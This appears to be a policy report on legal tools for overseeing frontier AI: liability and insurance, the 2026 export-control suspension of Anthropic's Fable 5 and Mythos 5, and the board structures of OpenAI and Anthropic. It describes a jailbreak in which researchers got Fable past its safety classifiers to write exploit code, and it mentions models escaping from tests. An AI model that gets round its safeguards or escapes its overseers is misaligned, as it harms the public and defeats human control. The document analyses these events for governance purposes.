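In April, federal judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause a separate suit over a murder-suicide while the state cases went ahead. According to the Daily Journal, he noted that a failure-to-warn claim depends on which risks the company knew about, and that knowing a user might harm himself is different from knowing he might harm someone else. For frontier risks, a company's tests for a particular kind of attack could therefore be important evidence of what it knew.

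Another California judge ordered OpenAI, before any verdict, to keep a man's ChatGPT account suspended until a further hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). His ex-girlfriend said that he had used ChatGPT to harass her and would use it again to plan threats. So courts can sometimes prevent harm as well as compensate for it. But this case involved a known user and a known target, and the public will not usually be able to identify either before a frontier model causes a disaster.

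### Europe's answer

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive makes software a product, including AI systems and software that customers use over the internet. American judges are still debating whether software is a product. The directive covers products that companies put on the EU market after 9 December 2026. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside a commercial activity.

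Claimants do not have to prove carelessness. If a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that its product was defective. The court can also presume a defect, or that the defect caused the harm, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or causal link is likely. The EU's separate rules on general-purpose models are also relevant, because breaking a mandatory safety rule can trigger the presumption of defect if the rule was meant to prevent that kind of harm.

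The directive also addresses some disputes over causation. A manufacturer's liability to the victim does not shrink merely because someone else's act contributed to the damage. If a criminal used a general-purpose model to hack a hospital, an injured patient might sue the developer. The hospital could not sue under the directive, which covers only individuals' claims for death, injury, and damage to private property or data. The patient would still have to show that the model was defective, which is difficult if it did what a capable programming tool should do.

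The directive's preamble excludes information as such from the definition of a product, so if a chatbot gives someone lethal instructions, European courts will have to decide whether the fault lay in the software or in the information.

### Why liability may fail in a catastrophe

Liability deters harm partly through the threat of damages, but a company cannot pay more than it has. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. If a developer worth $100 billion has a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, the expected harm is $1 billion. But the developer can lose at most $100 billion, so its own expected loss is only $100 million. Spending $500 million on a safeguard that removed the risk would therefore benefit society but lose money for the developer's shareholders.

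Causation also gets harder to prove as the disaster gets larger. After a pandemic, investigators might not find the person who released the virus. Even if they did, they might be unable to show which model helped, or that the attacker could not have got the same help from a library. If the attacker ran a downloaded model on their own computer, the developer would have no record of the conversation.

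Courts award damages after harm has occurred. Anthropic told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*), and no court could compensate anyone for the worst of those outcomes. The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed that when a developer causes a smaller accident through conduct that could have caused a much larger one, the court should add punitive damages for the larger risk. This could give developers a reason to act earlier, but it depends on a smaller accident happening first and on judges estimating the chance of a disaster that did not happen.

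### Nuclear power's layers of insurance

The American nuclear industry had a similar problem in the 1950s. Utilities would not build reactors because private insurers would not cover the worst possible accident. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 and most recently extended it in 2024, to 2065.

The operator of a large reactor must buy $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country must contribute up to about $166 million for each large reactor it owns, in annual instalments, however safe its own plants are. With about 95 reactors, the insurance and contributions together provide roughly $16 billion. The industry owes nothing beyond that, but Congress has promised to consider whatever further action is necessary, which could include spending public money.

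The Act also makes it easier for victims to claim compensation. In a serious accident, operators give up many of their usual legal defences, so claimants need not prove negligence. The operator's cover also pays for accidents that its suppliers caused, so victims do not have to work out which company was at fault. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, which was well within the first layer of cover, and no American accident has needed the second.

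Critics regard the cap as a subsidy, because utilities do not pay for insurance against the largest accidents. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office valued the subsidy at roughly $600,000 per reactor a year, though other estimates are far higher. The fund could also be much too small. In 2016 Japan's government estimated the cost of the Fukushima disaster at 21.5 trillion yen, then about $190 billion, or around twelve times what Price-Anderson provides. Defenders can reply that without the Act a utility might go bankrupt and leave victims with much less than $16 billion.

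Several writers have proposed similar schemes for AI. Cristian Trout, for example, would make developers strictly liable for the worst accidents and require them to carry insurance. The shared layer is the most interesting part to copy because it would give each developer a financial stake in its rivals' safety. But there are far fewer frontier developers than reactors. If five companies had to supply the same $16 billion, each would owe more than $3 billion.

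The nuclear scheme also depends on conditions that AI lacks. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can demand proof of insurance because nobody may run a reactor without its licence. A reactor accident happens at a known place, and investigators can measure the radiation. A flaw in one AI model, by contrast, could cause damage in thousands of places at once, and some of the people responsible might be running copies that no insurer knows about.

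### What AI insurers cover

Private insurance, which would be the first layer of cover, barely exists for AI catastrophes. Insurers can absorb one very large loss more easily than thousands of simultaneous claims, which a flaw in a widely used model could produce. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for much of the American insurance industry, introduced optional clauses that remove injuries caused by generative AI from general liability cover. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted broader exclusions for policies that protect directors and professional firms.

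Specialist firms have begun selling coverage for AI risks that general insurers exclude. Armilla, working with insurers at Lloyd's of London, covers losses when an AI system performs worse than promised. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company insures businesses against failures of their AI agents, with limits of up to $50 million, after having the agents tested against its own safety standard. An insurer that requires testing before it provides coverage can do some of a regulator's work, but these policies mainly protect businesses that use or sell AI applications.

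Frontier developers have far less insurance than they might need. In October 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million in coverage for emerging AI risks, although one person familiar with the policy said the amount was much lower. Even $300 million is less than a third of the $1 billion in damage at which an incident counts as catastrophic under California's SB 53.

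## Export controls used to halt two Anthropic models

In 2024 the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) published *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a memo on whether the US government could use its existing powers to track and license the chips developers use and the training and release of their models. It ranks those powers by likely usefulness, with the Defense Production Act first and export controls second, followed by emergency economic powers, conditions on federal money and the FTC's consumer-protection law. Laws against biological and chemical weapons are near the bottom.

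LawAI said that, in short, these powers could not amount to full oversight. Presidents do not usually create a licensing system for a major new technology without Congress, and LawAI thought that in most cases they should not. The powers also had gaps. For example, conditions on federal money might not bind a company that took none. But LawAI expected new uses of export controls soon, and in June 2026 the Commerce Department used them in a way that took two Anthropic models offline worldwide for almost three weeks.

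### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed this act in 1950 to organise industry for the Korean War. Section 705 lets the president demand information from companies to administer the act. The Commerce Department has mostly used it to survey industries that matter to defence. When LawAI wrote, the department had last surveyed AI in 1994.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, relied on the act to require companies developing the most powerful models to tell Commerce about their training runs, who held the model weights and how they protected those weights. Companies also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful. Commerce said it had begun to require this information by the end of January 2024. Unlike the older surveys, which described an industry at one moment, these reports had no end date. Critics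 objected that Congress wrote the act to increase production, not to restrict it. The LawAI memo calls that argument dubious, but says such an aggressive peacetime use raised a troubling question about presidential power.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Section 705 remains in force only through short extensions. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* explains that Congress moved the act's expiry date from 30 January to 30 September 2026, and does not list section 705 among the act's permanent provisions. In August the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) included another extension in its draft of a stopgap spending law. That law took effect in September and funds the government until 11 December, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. Section 705 will therefore probably lapse on that date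 unless Congress renews it.

Section 705 only lets the government collect information. Another part of the act lets the president allocate scarce goods, so in theory the government could reserve chips for developers that met its safety conditions. But no president had used the allocation power since the Cold War. Even during the Covid-19 pandemic, the government used the related power over contracts for its traditional purpose, to get companies to make more masks and ventilators.

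### How export controls work

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military applications. It keeps a list of more than 3,000 of them, including software and technical information as well as physical goods. A company may need a licence to send a listed item abroad, depending on the item and its destination.

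An export can also happen without anything leaving the country. If an engineer in California shows controlled technical plans to a Chinese colleague at the next desk, the law may treat that as an export to China, known as a "deemed export". The rule covers foreign nationals who are not permanent residents of the United States, and frontier developers employ many of them.

BIS normally changes its rules through a public process, but it can act much faster against one company by sending it an "is informed" letter. The letter tells the company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction because the item might reach a dangerous user. The requirement applies immediately, and the letter is usually confidential. In August 2022 BIS sent one to Nvidia about certain chips bound for China and Russia.

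The rules generally do not cover software that its owner has published without restricting redistribution. This exemption helps BIS avoid disputes over free speech, because in the 1990s courts struck down export rules against publishing encryption software. But it also means that a developer that lets anyone download its model's weights may escape a control that binds a more cautious rival that runs its model only on its own servers.

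Until 2026 the government applied these controls to AI mainly through chips. The Biden administration added the weights of advanced models in January 2025, but that May Trump's Commerce Department announced it would rescind the rule because it "would have stifled American innovation".

### From release to recall in three days

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that invited developers to let the government vet their most advanced models for up to a month before release. Participation was voluntary, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026).

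Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains. Anthropic sold Fable to the public with several layers of protection, including classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and only a few trusted organisations could use it, to defend against cyberattacks. The American government and Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before release.

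Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way past them. They prompted Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities, and it wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of their report. Officials tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, according to an Axios report that Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* cites.

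At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

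In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that the concern was a jailbreak, a method of getting around a model's safeguards. It had seen a demonstration that found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. Anthropic argued that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users. In its view, the same standard would stop almost all new releases, because every developer's safeguards have similar weaknesses.

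On 26 June the Commerce Department let selected American organisations use Mythos again, including their foreign employees. Anthropic's foreign employees could also use it again. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, although it also blocked more harmless programming requests. The company promised government testers earlier access to future models and their safeguards, quick reports of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for testing and research. It also promised to work towards a voluntary security standard for the industry. Anthropic described these as its own commitments, but in his 26 June letter the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, cited the company's commitment to work on standards for security assessments, according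 to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes him as later saying that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable, which had not needed anyone's approval eighteen days earlier.

### The request to OpenAI

OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-5.6 at the same time. The German broadcaster DW reports that the government asked the company to limit the model to vetted partners at first. OpenAI agreed. On 26 June it announced that it was starting with a small group whose names it had shared with the government, and called this a "short-term step" before a wider release.

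This was a request with no licence requirement behind it, but OpenAI had just watched the government take a competitor's best models off the market. Once an agency has used a power, companies will often comply with its requests without being ordered to. In *License to model* (2026), the law firm HSF Kramer asks how voluntary the new system of pre-release review really is after what happened to Anthropic.

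### What was new about the order

Brian Egan, a national-security lawyer, wrote one of the first legal assessments, *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, published by Just Security. Commerce had not published the letter, so Egan had to infer its legal basis. He thought it was probably an "is informed" letter under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Commerce sends these fairly regularly, usually about sales to particular customers with possible links to weapons programmes. Egan found no precedent for one that covered every foreign national in the world.

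Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, and it confirmed most of his guess. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two legal grounds. One is a section of the 2018 act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a rule about items that might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but it knows of no earlier case in which the government used these grounds to require a licence for all foreigners, whatever their country or purpose.

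Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* raises a more basic question: whether using a model counts as an export at all. A deemed export requires the "release" of technology or source code to a foreigner. Someone who uses Fable sends a request over the internet and gets an answer without seeing the weights or the code. BIS said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release. Three of its advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, place the remote use of software outside export controls, and they were still on its website in June. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under the export rules, which would make little sense if the rules already covered it.

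Commerce could reply that access to a model gives away some of the technology, because a foreign laboratory can send the model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers. Anthropic has often warned about this process, called distillation. But a comparison with ordinary software weakens Commerce's argument. The deemed-export rule excludes the version of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it with a lot of effort.

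Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is more sympathetic to the government. He calls the legal framework plausible because an answer that helps someone carry out a cyberattack might itself be controlled technology. But most of Fable's answers are harmless, so Commerce could justify blocking all of them only if Anthropic's safeguards could not be trusted to stop the dangerous ones. This legal theory therefore depends on the disputed facts about the jailbreak.

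### What Anthropic could have done about it

Anthropic could have applied for a licence, but the department that wrote the letter would have handled the application. It could also have gone to court, but the 2018 act exempts export-control decisions from the statute that people normally use to challenge federal agencies. A challenger therefore has to show that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, which is harder than showing that its decision was unreasonable.

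Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) points out that judges also give the government extra leeway on national security, and warns against assuming that Anthropic would win. Commentators had predicted in March that a separate Pentagon sanction against the company would quickly fail in court, but it was still in force in mid-June.

A customer, Legion LegalTech, sued instead. The legal-software company had built its platform on Fable and had employees in Canada. The Next Web (2026) reports that on 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to strike down the order. Legion argued that Commerce had gone beyond the export statute, and that a model's answers were "informational materials", which Congress has protected from some emergency controls. It dropped the case after the government restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export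 Controls in Law360* (2026), from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented it. The court never decided whether using a model is an export, so Commerce could send another letter on the same theory.

### The government's case

The government had good reasons to take the Amazon report seriously. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable is the same model with safeguards added. If those safeguards failed completely, anyone with a subscription, including foreign intelligence agencies, could have used that ability. On the first day, officials could not be sure whether Amazon had found a minor flaw in the safeguards or a serious one.

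Rozenshtein summarises the account of David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, who said that the administration first asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, reports that an unnamed senior official blamed the company's "recklessness". In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Dilyn Loveless sets out the case that a sweeping suspension is the cautious choice, because officials can stop the possible harm immediately and settle the technical argument later. A company can recover from a few weeks of lost sales more easily than a country can from an attack on its power grid.

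Later technical evidence mostly supports Anthropic. The company found that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's CAISI judged both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. Anthropic had an interest in these results, but the government lifted the controls after a fix for one narrow technique. The alarm was probably excessive, and running Amazon's prompts on a few older models before sending the letter might have shown that.

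Export law was also an odd way to deal with a jailbreak. The order barred only foreigners, so if Anthropic had been able to verify its customers' nationality, an American criminal could have kept using Fable. It worked as a safety recall only because the company could not tell foreign customers from American ones. Unlike most powers in this field, the order also applied inside Anthropic, but it excluded foreign employees regardless of what they were working on. Rozenshtein points out that some of them might have been needed to fix the problem.

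### Speed without criteria

No other legal power has stopped a frontier model so quickly. In a single evening, Anthropic lost the right to offer Fable to foreigners. By contrast, the FTC was still gathering evidence months into its investigation, and Britain's AI Security Institute cannot block a release. If a model really were helping thousands of people attack hospitals, a government would want a tool like the June letter.

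Developers cannot prepare for unwritten rules, and those that cooperate with a review would reasonably want to know what passing it means. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* objects that Commerce had published no criteria for its decision. The voluntary system did not supply any either. CEPA, a think tank on relations between Europe and America, says that the government reviewed and cleared Fable before launch, then disabled it within a day of a corporate complaint.

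Anthropic has since begun drafting criteria with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies. They propose scoring a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. Amazon's technique would presumably have scored low on the first measure, since much weaker models could do the same things. But the companies would be writing the test for their own products, and a government might reasonably set a lower threshold for acting than they would.

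The lack of reasons also made it impossible to rule out a political motive, and there was reason to suspect one. In February Anthropic had refused to loosen contract terms that barred the use of its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon gave the company an ultimatum in a dispute that also involved the Defense Production Act (explained in Grantham-Philips, 2026, *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*, Associated Press). Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk", which it had never done to an American company before. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, welcomed the June order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic.

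Officials reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. The Cato Institute argued that if the restrictions were legal and necessary, they ought to cover many more models. The request to OpenAI two weeks later is some evidence against a vendetta, because it suggests the administration was worried about powerful models in general. Still, OpenAI received a request before its launch, while Anthropic received an order after it had already launched. That difference might reflect Anthropic's refusal to withdraw Fable or its bad relations with the Pentagon, but outsiders can't tell which from the letter.

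Anthropic does not object to the government having the power to halt a model. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote earlier in June that the government should be able to block a model if an outside assessment finds unacceptable risks, with protection against political favouritism. The administration's critics mostly want a similar power with a proper procedure. A plan for a standards body followed in July. War on the Rocks, a national-security publication, carried a proposal for a statute that would put the burden of proof on the government. A restriction could continue only with a written decision and a finding confirmed by independent experts, and it would expire if the government missed its deadlines. Under such a statute, officials might still have been able to halt Fable on the evening of 12 June, but they would have had to show other experts what Amazon had found.

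## Company law and the special boards of OpenAI and Anthropic

Anthropic's directors could have withdrawn Fable without waiting for a letter from the Commerce Department. A company's board can stop a training run, delay a release or dismiss the chief executive, and it can act while a model is still in internal use. Whether directors would do any of this depends on who chooses them and whose interests they must serve. American company law has standard rules on both points, but OpenAI and Anthropic have each replaced some of them with their own arrangements.

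### What directors owe

In an ordinary US company, shareholders elect the directors, usually with one vote per share, and the directors appoint and supervise the chief executive. Directors owe the company a duty of care, which means informing themselves before making decisions. They also owe it a duty of loyalty, which means acting in good faith for the company and its shareholders rather than for themselves.

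OpenAI and Anthropic are both incorporated in Delaware, like most large American companies. Under the business judgment rule, judges there rarely second-guess a decision by informed directors who have no personal stake in it, even if it turns out badly. If a board studied a model's test results, discussed them honestly and approved a release that led to a disaster, its members would probably not be liable to shareholders.

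Directors who never looked at the danger have less protection. In the *Caremark* case of 1996, a healthcare company had paid about $250 million after its employees illegally rewarded doctors for referring patients. The judge, William Allen, said that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings such problems to their attention. Delaware's Supreme Court later held that directors fail in this duty if they make no attempt to set up a reporting system, or if they set one up and then consciously ignore it. The shareholder has to prove bad faith, and even gross carelessness is not enough. Allen called this kind of claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a shareholder to win on.

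Any money won in such a case goes to the company, because the shareholder sues on its behalf. The shareholder must also persuade the judge that the board cannot fairly decide whether to sue its own members.

### Ice cream and aircraft

Almost all of these claims failed until *Marchand v. Barnhill* in 2019. Blue Bell Creameries made only ice cream. In 2015 its products caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people, and the company recalled all its products and laid off more than a third of its workers. A shareholder obtained the board's minutes, which showed no committee on food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no rule that managers had to report on it. Tests had found listeria in Blue Bell's plants before the outbreak, but nothing in the minutes indicated that the directors had heard about the results.

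Blue Bell replied that it had followed food-safety regulations and that inspectors visited its plants. The Delaware Supreme Court held that this did not show the directors themselves had tried to oversee the company's most important risk. It let the claim proceed, and the case settled for $60 million.

In 2021 a Delaware judge applied the same reasoning to Boeing, after two crashes of its 737 MAX killed 346 people. According to the complaint, no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, and directors heard about safety mainly when managers chose to raise it. The shareholders also said the board treated the first crash as a public-relations problem. Boeing's directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid. The company also agreed to add a director with safety expertise and to appoint an ombudsperson to hear employees' concerns.

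Neither case went to trial. The courts ruled at an early stage, when judges assume that the shareholder's allegations are true, so no court found that the directors of Blue Bell or Boeing had acted in bad faith.

### A claim against an AI company's board

Suppose another of Anthropic's models escaped from a test, as four did in 2026, but this time the escape cost the company a billion dollars in fines and lost customers, and a shareholder sued the directors.

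The shareholder could easily show that keeping control of models is central to Anthropic's business, because the company sells little besides its models. This would be harder to show at Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind but earns most of its money from advertising.

A shareholder would find it difficult to prove that Anthropic's directors had no reporting system, because their board has a safety and risk committee, which Blue Bell and Boeing lacked. In October its members were Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. The shareholder would therefore have to show that directors ignored warnings. The best evidence would be minutes showing that the committee heard about the earlier escapes and did nothing.

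A lack of specific law used to be the biggest obstacle to suing directors for poor oversight. In 2022 a Delaware judge dismissed a claim against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company whose product Russian hackers had used to get into American government agencies. The committee responsible for cybersecurity had not briefed the full board on it for more than two years. But the directors had not let the company break any law on cybersecurity, and earlier successful claims had concerned lawbreaking, not ordinary business risk. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks, so directors who knowingly let a company ignore its framework would be letting it break the law, although a vague framework would protect them here too.

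The shareholder would also have to prove a loss to the company. Harm to people outside the company would count only to the extent that it cost Anthropic money.

### What a public benefit corporation changes

Anthropic and the business arm of OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, a type of for-profit company that names a public purpose in its charter. According to the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company's directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and its stated purpose of responsibly developing and maintaining advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity.

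The law permits directors to accept lower profits for the sake of that purpose but does little to make them do so. Under Delaware's statute, directors meet the balancing duty if they make an informed decision, have no conflict of interest, and do not reach a result that no sensible person would approve. Only shareholders, and not others whom the company affects, can sue to enforce this duty. They must together own at least 2% of the shares or, if the company is listed on a stock exchange, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less.

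Listing therefore made Anthropic's purpose much easier for investors to enforce, at least in principle. The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) that the company went public on 19 November at $83 a share. At that price, 2% of Anthropic was worth about $30 billion, but a group with roughly 24,000 shares could reach the $2 million threshold. The group would still have to convince a judge that the board had balanced interests irrationally, and there is almost no case law on how to prove that.

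Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) raised the possibility in June that investors might also pay less for a company that can put its purpose ahead of their returns. If so, Anthropic's public purpose would lower the price it received whenever it sold shares.

### Five days at OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at most valuable work, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it needed more money than donors would give, so it set up a business controlled by the nonprofit's board, whose directors owed their duty to the mission. Investors could earn profits up to a cap, and OpenAI advised them in their contract to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation".

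On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with them and gave no details. Microsoft, the largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to resign. The dismissal had put in doubt a planned share sale that valued the company at about $86 billion, and many of the employees stood to gain from it. Within five days the board agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left.

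The OpenAI board's legal power to dismiss Sam Altman was never seriously in question. The directors lost because the company's value lay in its staff, who could leave, and in the computing power that Microsoft supplied. A better-prepared board might have won. If it had published its evidence and spoken to Microsoft and senior employees beforehand, some staff might have stayed. But a board in a real emergency may have no time to build that support, and employees with valuable shares will always have a reason to oppose an expensive decision.

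It is also unclear whether this was a dispute about safety. A law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI's new board concluded in March 2024 that the directors had acted because trust had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development.

### How two attorneys general kept the nonprofit in charge

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan under which its nonprofit would have given up control of the business. The plan was subject to charity law, which requires a charity to use its assets for its charitable purpose and lets the state attorney general enforce that in court. OpenAI was incorporated in Delaware and had its headquarters in California, so it needed both states' attorneys general not to object. In May 2025 it dropped the part of the plan that ended the nonprofit's control. Its chair, Bret Taylor, acknowledged that the company had changed course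 in discussions with the two states, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025).

On 28 October 2025, OpenAI completed a revised restructuring that turned its business into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns about a quarter of the corporation. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, told Fortune (2025) that he would not oppose the deal in court because his office had secured concessions on safety and the use of charitable assets.

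One of those concessions, in the California Attorney General's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025), a signed agreement, requires the directors of the business to consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, when they deal with safety and security. This is stricter than the balancing that an ordinary public benefit corporation does. Its effect depends largely on what counts as a safety issue. A release date, for example, is both a commercial and a safety question, and managers will usually be the first to describe it to the board.

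Mondaq's *CA and DE AGs Secure Safety and Oversight Commitments* reports that the foundation also keeps the exclusive right to appoint and remove the directors of the business. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards or halt a release. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, attends the business's board meetings and receives all the safety information its directors get.

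OpenAI promised that within a year at least two members of the foundation's board, including Kolter, would not sit on the board of the business, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The other directors could still sit on both boards, and would then be supervising themselves. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the foundation's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. Weissman overlooks the nonprofit's attempt to do so in November 2023, but the way that attempt ended supports his wider point.

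The biggest improvement on the old arrangement is that somebody outside the company can enforce the new one. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* explains that the foundation must give the attorneys general 21 days' notice before it accepts any limit on its governance rights, and that they have reserved the right to go to court in a dispute. Members of the foundation's board also meet the attorneys general's offices twice a year, and senior people from the business meet them every quarter. These meetings let the states ask questions before anything goes wrong, though neither office specializes in AI.

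### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic has no nonprofit parent. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust has up to five trustees, who hold a single share of a special class, Class T, that lets them elect and remove most of the company's directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by the outside lawyers who drafted the arrangement, describes how it works. The arrangement gives the trust this power in stages. Trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic. They serve one-year terms and choose their own successors, so neither shareholders nor managers can simply vote in friendlier ones.

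The trust had trouble keeping its majority. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, lists seven board seats as of early October, four of them for the trust to fill. One of the trust's four directors had resigned in May, and the trustees had not replaced him. That left three directors from the trust and three from the shareholders, with the chief executive, Dario Amodei, able to break a tie. For more than four months, the people the trust was supposed to supervise could outvote its directors.

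Anthropic's trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy under the filing, according to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026). However, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, reports that they can block important decisions. The charter that loops examined helps reconcile the two accounts. Under it, Anthropic had to warn the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, and the trustees could then ask their directors to intervene.

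The trustees' expertise is another weak point. Anthropic describes them as having experience in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the four trustees serving in October were a global-health executive, a national-security specialist, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and a Harvard physicist. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the trust looks more like a body for good governance than one for AI safety. Trustees can hire advisers and appoint directors who know the technology, but they would have to be able to tell which candidates are good.

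### Who can overrule the trust

Outsiders argued for years about whether Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could survive a serious disagreement with investors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* said that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, but the company did not publish the thresholds. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that, without them, nobody could tell whether the trust could do anything that shareholders disliked. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* then offered a more reassuring reading of the charter, in which the Class T share lasts until the trust agrees to convert it. But loops pointed out that the procedure for dissolving the trust could be in the trust agreement, which was still secret.

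Anthropic published that agreement on 26 October 2026 as an exhibit to its share-offering documents, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). The documents also describe two new classes of share that give insiders more say. A company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders holds the single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters, including the election of every director the trust does not choose. The share has no claim on profits, and issuing more stock cannot dilute it. Other employees get Class E shares, which carry votes on only a few matters. They lose these shares if they join a competitor. Mowshowitz reads the documents as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust.

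At OpenAI, the staff overruled the board by threatening to resign. Anthropic has given its staff a formal role in a similar process. If the trust's directors dismissed Amodei, the founders and most employees, if they disagreed, might be able to defeat the trust without anyone leaving. Defenders of this arrangement can reply that it guards against serious mistakes by the trustees, whom no shareholder or regulator can vote out. Defenders might add that employees often notice safety problems before directors do. But the employees and founders also own stock, so they would have more to lose than the trustees in a dispute over an expensive delay.

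The founders' control could last for decades. The Class F share disappears only after the number of founders still at the company, out of the original seven, has been below three for 90 days. The board would then split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, so that an outsider who bought up the stock could not replace all the directors at once.

### What a public listing adds

A company that sells shares to the public has to describe the risks of its business. Investors who bought shares in the offering can sue over a materially misleading statement in the registration documents without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Directors are also liable unless they can show that they investigated with reasonable care. For later statements, investors generally have to prove intent or recklessness.

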